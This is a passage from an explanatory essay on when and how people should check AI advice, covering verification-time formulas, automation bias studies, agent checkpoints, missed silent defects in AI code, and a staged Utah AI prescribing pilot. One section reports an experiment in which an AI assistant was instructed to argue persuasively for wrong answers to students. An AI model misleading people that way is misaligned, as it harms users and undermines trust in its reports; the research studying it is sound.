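Working alone can be the better choice when the stakes are higher. If each escaped error wasted 6,000 minutes, working alone would take an average of 210 minutes, including time lost to errors, while checking an advisor who errs 20 per cent of the time would take 257. Checking leaves errors in 4 per cent of pages, twice the bookkeeper's own rate, and at these stakes the extra errors outweigh the time saved.

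People who don't have time to check every answer should start with the checks that remove the most expected loss per minute. The answers that look most doubtful are not always the ones to check first. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) studies groups of AI systems that vote on an answer, with a limited number of checks by a separate verifier. In one of its settings, nine systems each err 20 per cent of the time on ordinary questions and 90 per cent of the time on the one question in ten that misleads them. A unanimous vote is then wrong 24 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for a 5–4 vote, because all nine systems agree on the right answer to only 13 per cent of ordinary questions but on the same wrong answer to 39 per cent of misleading ones.

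A verifier who errs 2 per cent of the time on every question should check the unanimous votes first. But if the misleading questions also fool the verifier half the time, the verifier should check the close votes first, because checking a 5–4 vote reduces the chance of error by 18 percentage points and checking a unanimous vote reduces it by 11.

### How long to look

A bookkeeper can usually stop checking early or carry on. The mathematician Bernard Koopman worked out how long a search should last for the US Navy in the 1940s, and Lijo applies the result to checking. If there is an error and the checker looks steadily, with no idea where it is, the chance of having found it after V minutes is

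s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/κ),

where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error that is there.

After V minutes, the probability that an error remains is q × e^(−V/κ). The checker finds a remaining error at a rate of 1/κ per minute, and finding it saves L − r. Another minute is therefore worthwhile as long as

q × e^(−V/κ) × (L − r) / κ > 1.

Setting the two sides equal and solving for V gives the best checking time,

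V = κ × ln(q / q†), where q† = κ / (L − r).

If the advisor's error rate q is below the threshold q†, even the first minute doesn't pay.

A 15-minute check that finds 80 per cent of errors corresponds to a κ of 9.3 minutes, so the bookkeeper's threshold is about 1.6 per cent. This is half the earlier break-even rate of 3.2 per cent, because a quick look can be worthwhile even when a full 15-minute check is not.

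Lijo's own example uses a κ of 5 minutes and the same L and r, which puts the threshold at 0.85 per cent. The checker should spend 18 minutes on a page from an advisor that errs 30 per cent of the time, 12 minutes if the rate is 10 per cent and 6 minutes if it is 3 per cent. In each case the checker stops when the chance of a remaining error has fallen to 0.85 per cent, so 8.5 errors escape per 1,000 pages whichever of these advisors prepared them. Lijo concludes that a more reliable advisor saves time but doesn't reduce escaped errors until it becomes so reliable that checking stops.

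Making answers easier to check reduces escaped errors. If clear references to the source documents halved κ to 2.5 minutes, the threshold and the share of escaped errors would both fall to 0.42 per cent. Checking an advisor who errs 10 per cent of the time would also take 8 minutes instead of 12.

### When checking isn't a steady search

Whether the rate of escaped errors stays constant depends on the shape of s(V). The checker should stop when the chance of a remaining error falls to 1 / (h × (L − r)), where h is the rate at which they are currently finding errors that remain. In a steady search h is constant, so this threshold is too. The table compares the steady search with two other patterns. In the second column, the checker finds obvious errors quickly and subtle ones slowly, with s(V) = 1 − e^(−√(V/κ)). In the third, the bookkeeper only has to look up nine figures, at three minutes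 each, and looking up all nine finds every error.

| Advisor's error rate | Escapes per 1,000, steady search | Escapes per 1,000, obvious errors first | Escapes per 1,000, nine figures to look up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8.5 | 36 | 0 |
| 10% | 8.5 | 24 | 0 |
| 3% | 8.5 | 14 | 30 |
| 1% | 8.5 | 7 | 10 |
| 0.5% | 5 | 4 | 5 |

If obvious errors come first, a more reliable advisor leads to fewer escaped errors, but with the nine figures, more errors escape when the advisor's error rate falls from 10 to 3 per cent. Each lookup is equally likely to find the error, so it is best to do all nine or none, and below an error rate of 4.6 per cent it is best to do none. When Lijo gave AI reviewers a task of this kind, they looked up either nothing or everything in 96 per cent of the reviews.

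Lijo also tested other curves and reports that the formula for checking time fails for them. It is therefore safer to treat the constant rate as a warning that better advice may not improve results, rather than as a general law. The constant rate probably fits a lawyer's search for missing court decisions, which has no natural end, better than a check of ten citations.

### Trusting too much or too little

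The formula for V requires the advisor's error rate, which people often misjudge. Suppose the true rate is 30 per cent but the checker believes it is 3 per cent. In Lijo's example, they will check for 11.5 minutes less than they should and let through ten times as many errors, 8.5 per cent instead of 0.85. They will appear to work faster, but the extra errors lose them about 45 minutes a page on average, a net loss of 33.5 minutes.

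Now suppose the checker makes the opposite mistake and overestimates the error rate tenfold. They spend 11.5 minutes too long on each page and prevent errors worth 4.5 minutes, a loss of only 7. For someone who believes the error rate is 1/m of its true value, the expected loss is

κ × (m − 1 − ln m),

provided they still do some checking.

A person who is unsure how reliable an advisor is should therefore lean towards checking more. They should also be slow to stop checking, since by the rule of three it takes about 3/q† cases without an error to be confident that the advisor's error rate is below the threshold. But Lijo's model assumes that a checker never mistakes a right answer for an error. A checker who overestimates the error rate may keep looking until they find something to "correct", and if that damages right answers, excessive checking is worse than the formula suggests.

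### When somebody else pays for the errors

The bookkeeper in these examples bears the whole loss from a missed error, but an employee often bears only part of it. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses what share of their tasks to give to an AI system and how hard to check its answers. A worker who finds an error redoes the task by hand. The gain or loss from delegating is proportional to the share delegated, so the worker does best by delegating either everything or nothing. The possible outcomes are manual work, checked delegation and unchecked delegation.

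In the paper's illustration, the worker is right 75 per cent of the time and the AI system 65 per cent. Getting an answer right instead of wrong is worth 14 units of effort to the worker and 26 to the employer, who bears only 30 per cent of the burden of the worker's effort. Two workers each need 1.25 units of effort to do a task by hand and differ only in how well they check. With the same effort, one would catch 21.5 per cent of the AI system's errors and the other 22.9 per cent.

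| | Slightly worse checker | Slightly better checker |
|---|---|---|
| Best choice for the worker | Do everything by hand | Delegate everything and check it |
| Right answers | 75% | 71% |
| Effort per task | 1.25 | 0.67 |

The better checker gains 0.02 units per task by delegating, and the employer loses 0.86. Delegating saves this worker a lot of effort for a small drop in accuracy, and the employer bears most of the loss from that drop. Neither worker is lazy or mistaken about the AI system. Delegation by a much better checker would benefit both sides. For workers like these, the employer gains once they catch about 37 per cent of the errors.

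A more accurate AI system can also make results worse. For example, a worker who catches almost no errors and needs 1 unit of effort per task does best working by hand when the system is right 65 per cent of the time. If the system improves to 70 per cent, the worker's rational choice is to delegate everything without checking, and the share of right answers falls from 75 to 70 per cent.

These changes are sudden because the model assumes that gains are proportional to the share of tasks delegated. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that rises more steeply as the worker delegates more, some workers delegate only part of their tasks and the change is gradual, but the conflict with the employer remains.

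They also show how to fit the model to real data, using a clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases with and without AI. Working alone, the clinician got all 14 possible findings right in 17 cases. With AI, the clinician did so in 15 cases and took about a third less time. The AI alone got all the findings right in 14 cases. These figures resemble those in the table above, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance, and the researchers present them as an illustration, not a test.

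An employer can respond by paying more for right answers or, if checking leaves a visible trace, by paying for the checking itself. In the model, paying for visible checks leads more workers to check and reduces the number of cases in which delegation hurts the employer.

Sellers of AI answers also choose between saving effort and preventing errors. Iyidogan and Ozkes (2025), in *Agentic AI and Hallucinations*, model firms that buy answers from AI developers, check them and resell them. Customers leave a firm after one wrong answer. If future business is worth nothing to the firms, they don't check. Otherwise they check more when more of their customers have a lot to lose, as in law or medicine. This is encouraging, but the result depends on customers noticing wrong answers, which buyers of credence goods such as dental treatment often can't do.

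### Checking work in many steps

AI agents often do long tasks, such as booking a trip, in which an early mistake spoils everything after it. If each of ten steps is right 90 per cent of the time, the whole task is right only 35 per cent of the time. The user can check every step, which takes almost as much attention as doing the task, or check only the finished result and risk having to start again.

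Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, first watched eight people use agents. Most of them followed the same sequence. They looked at the result, went back through the steps to find the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest. The researchers then wrote a formula for the expected time from the last checked step i to the end of the task, if the next check comes after step j:

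time to check step j
+ P(steps i + 1 to j are all right) × (best expected time from j to the end)
+ the sum, over each step m that could be the first mistake, of P(m is the first mistake) × (time to find it, explain it and redo the work + best expected time from there).

A computer can solve this by starting at the end of the task, where there is always a check, and working backwards. For each earlier step, it tries every possible next checkpoint and keeps the one that gives the shortest time, using the times it has already calculated for later steps.

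Checking partway through a task can save time when the agent makes a mistake early. Suppose an agent takes 20 seconds for each step of a ten-step task and makes a mistake in step 2. If the user checks only at the end, the agent redoes steps 2 to 10, which takes 180 seconds. If the user also checks after step 5, the agent redoes only steps 2 to 5, which takes 80 seconds. If the mistake is in step 9, the agent redoes two steps either way, and the extra check may only add time.

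Zhou and colleagues compared calculated checkpoints with checking only at the end in a trial with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents in shopping, image editing and a cooking game. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps, and the researchers planted the mistakes. People finished in an average of 229 seconds with the checkpoints and 265 seconds when they checked only at the end, a saving of 13.54 per cent. The checkpoints saved about 29 per cent of the time when the mistake came early and 2 per cent when it came in the middle, but added 4.5 per cent when it came late. Of the 48 people, 39 preferred the checkpoints.

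The trial probably overstates the average time saved, because every comparison used a task with a mistake in it. At the accuracy rates the researchers assumed, about a third of such tasks would have no mistakes, and extra checks on those would only add time. Today's agents also make fewer mistakes than the ones Zhou and colleagues reviewed, so the formula would now give fewer checkpoints. But the formula accounts only for time, and a step that nobody can undo, such as sending an email or deleting a file, is worth checking beforehand even if the agent rarely gets it wrong.

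### How checking limits the time saved

If people review every answer, the review time limits how much faster the work can get. If a task takes H minutes by hand, and requesting, waiting for and reviewing the advisor's answer takes P minutes, the advisor can make the task at most H/P times faster, even if it never makes a mistake.

In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI tested AI models on tasks from real jobs. On one set of these tasks, as Lijo recounts, experts needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 to review an AI system's attempt. GPT-5, released in 2025, needed about 4.5 minutes, roughly 90 times faster than the experts. It produced work that graders preferred to the expert's 39 per cent of the time. If an expert reviews each attempt and redoes the other 61 per cent from scratch, the speedup is

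404 / (4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404) ≈ 1.12.

If the expert could fix every poor attempt instantly, the speedup would be 404 / 113.5, or about 3.6. A perfect model that took as long to answer would give no greater speedup.

Models have improved a great deal since then, which moves the speedup towards its upper limit of 3.6. If only 10 per cent of attempts needed redoing, the speedup would be 2.6. To get past 3.6, people would have to review faster or skip some reviews. Halving the review time would raise the limit to nearly 7.

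*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reports newer timings for work with AI on GDPval tasks, including the expert's time for setting up the AI system, watching it, and reviewing and correcting its work. On some tasks the total was longer than the time another expert needed without AI, though differences between the two experts may explain part of that. The research group METR found that experienced software developers took 19 per cent longer with AI in early 2025. In a follow-up late that year, the developers who returned took about 18 per cent less time with AI, but there were only nine of them, and METR warned that selection might have affected the result.

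A faster result may also contain more errors. Lijo re-examines an experiment in which management consultants used GPT-4 on a task chosen because the model handled it badly. Consultants with GPT-4 and some training in its use finished 11.5 minutes sooner than those without it, but were right 60 per cent of the time instead of 84.5 per cent. Using GPT-4 on this task therefore saved time overall only if catching and undoing a wrong answer later took less than about 47 minutes (11.5 minutes divided by the 0.245 difference in accuracy).

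Errors that escape review often come back as extra work, and *Queue & AI* (2026) argues that this can slow a whole office down even when each task is faster. If an office receives 8 cases a day at random times and can handle 10, the standard queueing formula gives an average of half a day per case, including waiting. Suppose AI raises the capacity to 12, but a quarter of the cases come back for correction each time they are finished. The office then has to handle 10.7 cases a day, and the average case takes a full day in total, even though timing only the individual tasks would show a 20 per cent increase in speed.

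### Will checking become the bottleneck?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect this limit to affect the whole economy. The cost of having AI do a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result depends on an expert's wage and experience and on how long it takes to learn whether the result was right, and they expect it to fall much more slowly. More and more tasks will then be cheap to automate but too expensive to verify.

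They argue that firms will often use AI for these tasks without checking, because the firm keeps the savings while other people bear much of the risk. Expertise may also decline, since junior employees learn to judge work by doing the routine tasks that AI is taking over. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) supports this point with a separate model. Under its conditions, better routine checks make it rational for an organisation to maintain less human checking skill, although its expected costs fall overall.

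Checking is getting cheaper too. Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, notes that AI can improve the speed and quality of reviewing as well as research. In *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026), judging a claim with cheap AI scores and selective human checks cost 35 to 39 per cent less than using people alone, and the saving was largest when the permitted error rate was lowest. Catalini and colleagues argue that AI checks of AI work are falsely reassuring because the systems share blind spots, though proof checkers and software tests largely avoid that problem.

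Their definitions also make the conclusion look stronger than it is. Once a check becomes measurable, such as whether a program passes a test, they count it as part of doing the work, not as verification, so whatever verification remains is expensive almost by definition. Their formula also counts the expert's time for the whole period until the outcome is known, to reflect the expert's continuing liability, even though a doctor whose advice takes ten years to prove right or wrong does not spend ten years checking it.

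People also don't have to check everything. With Lijo's figures, a checker should spend about 12 minutes on each answer when the advisor errs 10 per cent of the time, and 6 minutes when it errs 3 per cent. If the error rate fell to 3 per cent and AI produced twice as many answers, total checking time would hardly change. Verification becomes a bottleneck only if the number of answers grows faster than checking time per answer falls.

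Even when checking an answer takes little effort, people still have to understand it. Aaronson quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, as saying she could not read OpenAI's proof of it without AI help. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, expects people to eventually read and understand such proofs and write better versions, but expects this to take time.

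The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, now has this problem on a large scale. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, it received about 800 papers in each of the two previous years. The organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules, because AI has made it much easier to write a paper without understanding the subject. *STOC 2027 Submissions*, the public list, contains 1,665 papers. That is about 17 for each of the committee's 99 members, compared with about 8 each if there had been 800 papers. The list doesn't show how many of the extra papers exist because of AI, but submissions to another conference, ICLR, tripled in a year, from 20,000 to 60,000.

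STOC responds by limiting the number of papers and making them easier to judge. Its *Call for Papers* allows each author at most five submissions and requires a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author explains the work. Watching every video once would take roughly 700 hours, so the *Author Video Instructions* don't require reviewers to watch them. But reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

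In the decision rule, the video is a check with a low c. It can expose authors who don't understand their own paper, but it is weak evidence of whether the theorem is true, and it will produce false alarms. Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026) supports requiring extra effort from people who generate papers with a few prompts, but raises the concern that the video will count against authors who aren't native speakers of English.

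Universities face the same shortage of attention when they hire. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, reports a proposal by theory faculty that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and test more thoroughly whether the candidate understands them. As a department chair, Fortnow asked each applicant for a single paper, but isn't sure that every paper was read.

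## How people check AI advice, and which errors get past them

The calculations for the bookkeeper assumed that a 15-minute check finds 80 per cent of errors. In practice, the share depends on the advice as well as the time spent, because people who have been given an answer often miss things they would have noticed on their own. Psychologists began measuring this in the 1990s, in studies of pilots and cockpit computers.

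### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of looking and thinking for oneself. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) demonstrated it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* with students in a simple flight simulator. The students had to keep the aircraft on course, watch a set of gauges and respond when a reading called for action. Some also had a computer that monitored the gauges and gave instructions. The gauges were always accurate, but the computer was very reliable without being perfect.

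The computer failed to announce a few events. Students who had the computer noticed 59 per cent of these events, while students without it noticed 97 per cent. Missing something because the system didn't announce it is an *error of omission*. On other occasions the computer recommended the wrong action although the gauges contradicted it, and the students responded correctly only 35 per cent of the time. Following such advice is an *error of commission*.

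Checking in this experiment took only a glance at a gauge, so lack of skill can't explain the result. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that experts are affected as well as beginners, that practice alone doesn't cure the problem, and that people monitor a system less when other tasks compete for their attention. But one of the main reasons for having such a system is to free people's attention for other tasks, so some loss of monitoring may be reasonable.

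### When checking is easier or better paid

If people skip checks partly to save effort, they should accept fewer wrong answers when checking is easier or better rewarded. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) tested this by having 731 people solve mazes. Each maze had four exits, only one of which connected to the start. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was right for 80 per cent of the mazes, about as often as people working alone. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of the system's wrong suggestions that people accepted.

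| What the researchers changed | Effect on overreliance |
|---|---|
| Used a 25 × 25 maze instead of a 10 × 10 one, showing only the suggested exit | Higher |
| Drew the system's path on the maze | No clear change in these two sizes, but lower in a 50 × 50 maze |
| Described the path in words ("left, up, right") instead of drawing it | Higher than with the drawing, and no different from showing no path |
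| Turned the path blue after it crossed a wall | None at all among 15 people |
| Paid 50 cents for each right answer instead of 1 cent | Lower |

Every wrong path crossed a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake. Tracing the path saved little effort in a small maze, which was easy to solve anyway, but it saved a great deal in the largest maze, where more people did the tracing.

These results are good evidence that overreliance is partly a choice. But the blue path is less useful than it looks, because a system that could recognise its own illegal moves could also avoid making them. The bonus was also generous, since eight right answers at 50 cents each would have doubled the $4 that people earned for about 20 minutes in the other experiments.

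### Fewer people say "I don't know"

People who can't check an answer can still withhold judgement. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether access to AI makes people less willing to do so. They ran five experiments with 3,132 participants, who could always decline to answer. The six questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, chosen because people seldom write about them online. The AI model used in the experiments got the questions wrong almost every time.

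In three of the experiments, some participants also gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money if they declined to answer. The table gives the share of questions people declined.

| Experiment | No AI | AI | No AI, money at stake | AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: AI answers live on request | 36% | 6% | | |
| 1b: AI answers stored beforehand | 44% | 3% | | |
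| 2: people also rate their confidence | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3: reminder of the stakes at every question | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4: AI answer appears without a request | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Without money at stake, people with AI got 9.2 per cent of the questions right, compared with 27.5 per cent for people without it. The people with AI must have given up some right answers that they knew or could have guessed. In the experiment that measured confidence, it was 75.9 out of 100 with AI and 29.6 without.

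Money made people consult the AI less often, and they got more answers right, but the improvement was limited. In the fourth experiment, the share of right answers among people with AI rose from 7 to 14 per cent. These people declined 7 per cent of questions and got 79 per cent wrong, losing an average of about 39 cents over the six questions. People without AI lost about 4 cents, and anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

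Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people's deference to the AI can't have been sensible delegation, because the AI was nearly always wrong. But the participants had no particular reason to expect it to fail on these questions. The leading models that the researchers also tried often answered them correctly, except for one about a vehicle, which none of them got right. Confidence of 76 out of 100 would have been about right for an advisor who is right three times in four. The experiments therefore show how badly people can do when a seemingly capable advisor meets a kind of question it can't answer, but not how often this happens, or whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right.

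### What an average can hide

An AI system is right on some questions and wrong on others, and an overall score mixes the two. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) separated them in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a factual claim was true. Three people judged each question, and the researchers took the most common answer.

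Without help, these groups of three were right on 62.5 per cent of the questions. With three suggested answers from an AI model, each with a short reason, they were right on 61.7 per cent. The help made almost no difference to overall accuracy, but on questions that the model got wrong when tested alone, the groups' accuracy fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent. The table converts the results into right answers per 1,000 questions.

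| | Model right (653 questions) | Model wrong (347 questions) | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without help | 498 | 127 | 625 |
| People with three suggested answers | 546 | 71 | 617 |

With the help, people gave 48 more right answers where the model was right and 56 fewer where it was wrong. If they are there to catch the model's mistakes, the second column matters most, and they caught 44 per cent fewer mistakes. If the bookkeeper's success rate fell in the same proportion, from 80 to 45 per cent, the error rate would have to reach 5.7 per cent, instead of 3.2, for a 15-minute check to be worthwhile.

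A second kind of help had a similar effect. Another model divided each task into parts, filled in those it was confident about and left the rest to the person. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5 per cent, but accuracy on questions the model got wrong fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent. On one set of questions, the model filled in 96 per cent of the parts, so people were mostly reviewing its work.

Offering alternatives did little to protect people from the model's top-ranked answer when it was wrong. The researchers showed the three suggestions in random order and hid the model's ranking. On a set of questions about lying AI systems, when the top-ranked suggestion was wrong and another was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11 per cent of the time, which is worse than picking at random. The reasons given for the wrong answer were presumably more convincing.

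Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational, so the people who had help may have differed from the others in other ways. The model's answers also came from a separate run, so the model did not always give people wrong advice on the questions it was counted as getting wrong. The exact size of the loss is therefore uncertain, but the loss appeared with two models and two kinds of help.

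### Finding out that an advisor is wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that people keep listening to an advisor that is repeatedly wrong unless somebody tells them about its mistakes. Students answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. The researchers chose an answer to each of the five and instructed the assistant to argue for it as persuasively as it could.

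In the third of four experiments, the assistant argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations with some students, and for the wrong answer in all four with others. In the fifth, it tried to talk every student out of a right answer that they had been, on average, 95 per cent sure of. The table shows how often it succeeded.

| | Assistant right four times | Assistant wrong four times |
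|---|---|---|
| Students saw the right answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Students saw no answers | 38% | 48% |

The difference between 38 and 48 per cent could easily be due to chance. Feedback had large effects. It protected students from the bad assistant but made them more vulnerable to a single mistake by the good one.

Even feedback didn't protect students well on questions they were unsure about. The last conversation in the first experiment was about such a question, and 61 per cent of students who got feedback still accepted the assistant's answer after seeing it fail four times. Without feedback, about 90 per cent accepted the answer, regardless of how often the assistant had failed before.

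Part of the assistant's influence came from the conversation itself. In the third experiment, conversations changed students' minds 42 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for a bare statement of the answer. In the fourth, students followed AI advisors more often than human ones (83 per cent compared with 65 per cent).

An assistant instructed to mislead is an extreme case, so these percentages don't apply to everyday use. But everyday users probably need feedback too, and they can get it from a log of scored answers.

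### Who checks, and how

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. About three quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they check AI output at least some of the time, often against other online sources. This may overstate how much people check, since they were describing their own habits.

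*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) used a browser extension to log the pages that 199 people visited while answering six factual questions with a chatbot's help. The chatbot got three of the six wrong. Some people checked everything and others checked nothing. This is a poor use of limited time, because the decision to check depended more on how much they already trusted chatbots than on the answer in front of them.

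The chatbot linked to its sources, but these made up only 1 per cent of the pages people visited, excluding visits to other AI tools. Consulting another AI source was associated with higher accuracy, but searching the web was not. A likely explanation is that the researchers had taken the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results, so people who searched the web often met the same mistake again. The finding is therefore a weak reason to prefer a second chatbot in general, and it need not conflict with the evidence that AI systems share mistakes.

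People also agreed with a chatbot's wrong answers more often when its tone was friendly. Some people had a chatbot that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis, while others had a neutral one that gave the same facts.

People also misjudge when it is worth asking an AI system. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 2,691 people short tasks such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medalist. People expected AI to save them 55.7 seconds a task on average, but it saved 7.5. They accurately estimated how long they would take alone, but the tasks took about twice as long with AI as they had expected. They spent more than half of that time writing or pasting in the request. On the easier tasks, people with AI were 10 seconds slower.

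Using AI didn't correct this impression. People whom Yu and colleagues had told to use it for two tasks chose it for 44.5 per cent of the next ones, compared with 27.7 per cent for people who had first worked alone. The tasks were simple, so the result is weak evidence about how people would handle a legal memo. But for a sum like 27 + 56, working alone is faster and leaves no advice to check.

### Ways to help people check

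When people write down their own answer before seeing the advice, the advice can't influence that answer, and any disagreement shows them what to check. In *To Trust or to Think*, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested this and similar measures, such as making people wait for the advice. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, such measures led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions but also fewer right ones, and people did best with the designs they liked least.

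Answering first also takes nearly as long as working alone. In the earlier example of a layperson and an expert, the layperson would have to answer 100 questions and look into 42 disagreements to catch at most 6 mistakes. That may be worthwhile for a diagnosis, but it rarely is for a routine email.

Another approach is to mark the uncertain parts of an answer, so that users know what to check. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three ways of doing this with 192 people, who each answered eight medical questions. Half of the AI's answers were wrong.

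| What the AI's uncertainty referred to | Agreed with the AI | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 67% | 66% |
| The whole answer | 66% | 62% |
| Each step of the reasoning | 67% | 65% |
| Individual words | 73% | 65% |

None of the markings improved accuracy. Marking words made people agree with the AI more often, perhaps because they took the unmarked words as confirmed. The figure for a word measures how likely the model was to choose that word, so it can be low when "large" and "big" would both fit, and high for the words of a false claim.

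Marking uncertainty at each step reduced checking, even though it seems closer to what a user needs. People clicked on links for about 32 per cent of questions, compared with 56 per cent when the AI showed no uncertainty, and searched the web for 25 per cent instead of 34. They apparently treated the markings as a substitute for looking things up. That would be reasonable if the markings were reliable, but the AI often expressed confidence when it was wrong. Marking particular claims might still work with better-calibrated estimates.

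Research better supports showing users evidence from outside the AI system. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed studies of how users respond to plausible but false AI answers. Sources tended to reduce reliance on wrong answers because they make checking easier, while explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. Shi and colleagues cite a fact-checking experiment in which people used AI help more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence without the AI's verdict. Reaching the conclusion themselves takes readers longer, but it makes them read the evidence.

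But people have to open the sources, and hardly anyone did in the study by Yazan and colleagues. People opened them much more often in the medical study, which displayed links and a search panel prominently and asked people after each question which they had used. A link beside each claim to the exact passage would reduce the work of checking more than a list of websites at the end.

General warnings that AI can make mistakes are the easiest measure for a company to introduce, but Blanchard and colleagues found weak and mixed evidence that they help. In one study, such a warning did not change how medical students used ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail look more promising, and they helped people detect errors in three kinds of task. For example, "This tool often confuses refunds with cancellations" gives a bookkeeper a specific error to look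 for. The extra work falls mainly on whoever tests the system and keeps the description up to date.

### When checking becomes a formality

A person can carry out every step of a check without testing anything that matters. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 36 people who completed six short Python tasks using an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in a third of the tasks and failed the supplied tests in another third. In the rest, it contained a *silent defect*, meaning it passed the supplied tests but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

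People fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects. When they missed one, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 per cent of cases. Beginners fixed 17 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, though each group had only six or seven people. Frequent use of AI agents made no noticeable difference.

A visible failure seems to make people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with failed tests, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Eleven cases are too few for a precise estimate. People also fixed more silent defects in the second half of the session, after seeing how their first three solutions had turned out (51 per cent, up from 28), though practice may account for some of that improvement.

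Because confidence is a poor guide, users need other signs that their checking has become a formality. The study and the interviews before it suggest several.

- *The check is unusually quick.* People spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the defect and 10.8 on those where they fixed it, although part of the difference is the time the repair took.
- *The user looks only at whether the result seems to work.* One person interviewed described trying a few functions and carrying on without reading the code.
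- *The user's replies have shrunk to "yes" and "this did not work, fix this".* Someone can stay busy in this way for an hour without considering whether the work is right.
- *The user can't name a mistake that the check would have caught.* A bookkeeper who added up a column can say that it would have exposed a missing figure. One who read the page and found it plausible may have no such answer.
- *The user feels less thorough than usual.* Of the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed another, 10 rated themselves more thorough on the one they fixed, and only one rated themselves less thorough.

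A long run of checks that find nothing is also a warning. If the bookkeeper's AI system makes an error on 10 per cent of pages and the check finds 80 per cent of them, checking 50 pages should turn up about four errors. The chance of finding none is 0.92⁵⁰, or about 1.5 per cent. Either the system makes fewer errors than the bookkeeper thought, in which case fewer checks may be enough, or the check misses more of them than the bookkeeper thought.

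To test how well the bookkeeper catches the system's errors, a colleague can plant ten of the kind it makes, then remove any that remain before the pages go to print. Someone who catches 80 per cent of errors would find three or fewer of the ten in less than one test in a thousand.

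## Handing over decisions in stages and taking them back

Once the bookkeeper knows how often the AI system errs, they may decide to stop reviewing every page. A cautious user can delegate gradually, first approving every answer before it takes effect, then reviewing every answer afterwards, and finally reviewing only a sample. Each step reduces protection, because approval can stop an error, later review can only limit the damage, and a sample misses most errors.

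### Utah's acne pilot

On 5 October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health began prescribing acne treatments to adults in Utah. The state had agreed to relax its rules for one year to see whether this is safe. The system examines photographs of the patient's face and answers to a questionnaire, and can choose only from an approved list of creams and gels. *Hard stops* prevent it from prescribing for some patients, including those who are pregnant or have severe acne.

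The stages in this table come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* and from the company's account in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

| Stage | Patients | Review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two doctors independently approve each prescription beforehand | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
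| 3 | Later patients | A doctor reviews at least 10% of cases each month, and every case with a side effect | Until the pilot ends |

Other accounts differ on the details. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews in stage 2 and a weekly sample in stage 3. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that stage 2 covers about 500 patients in addition to the first 100.

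The pilot moves to the next stage only if the system has agreed with the doctors in at least 95 per cent of cases, with no serious adverse events and no missed hard stops, and the state has approved the move in writing.

### What a clean record would show

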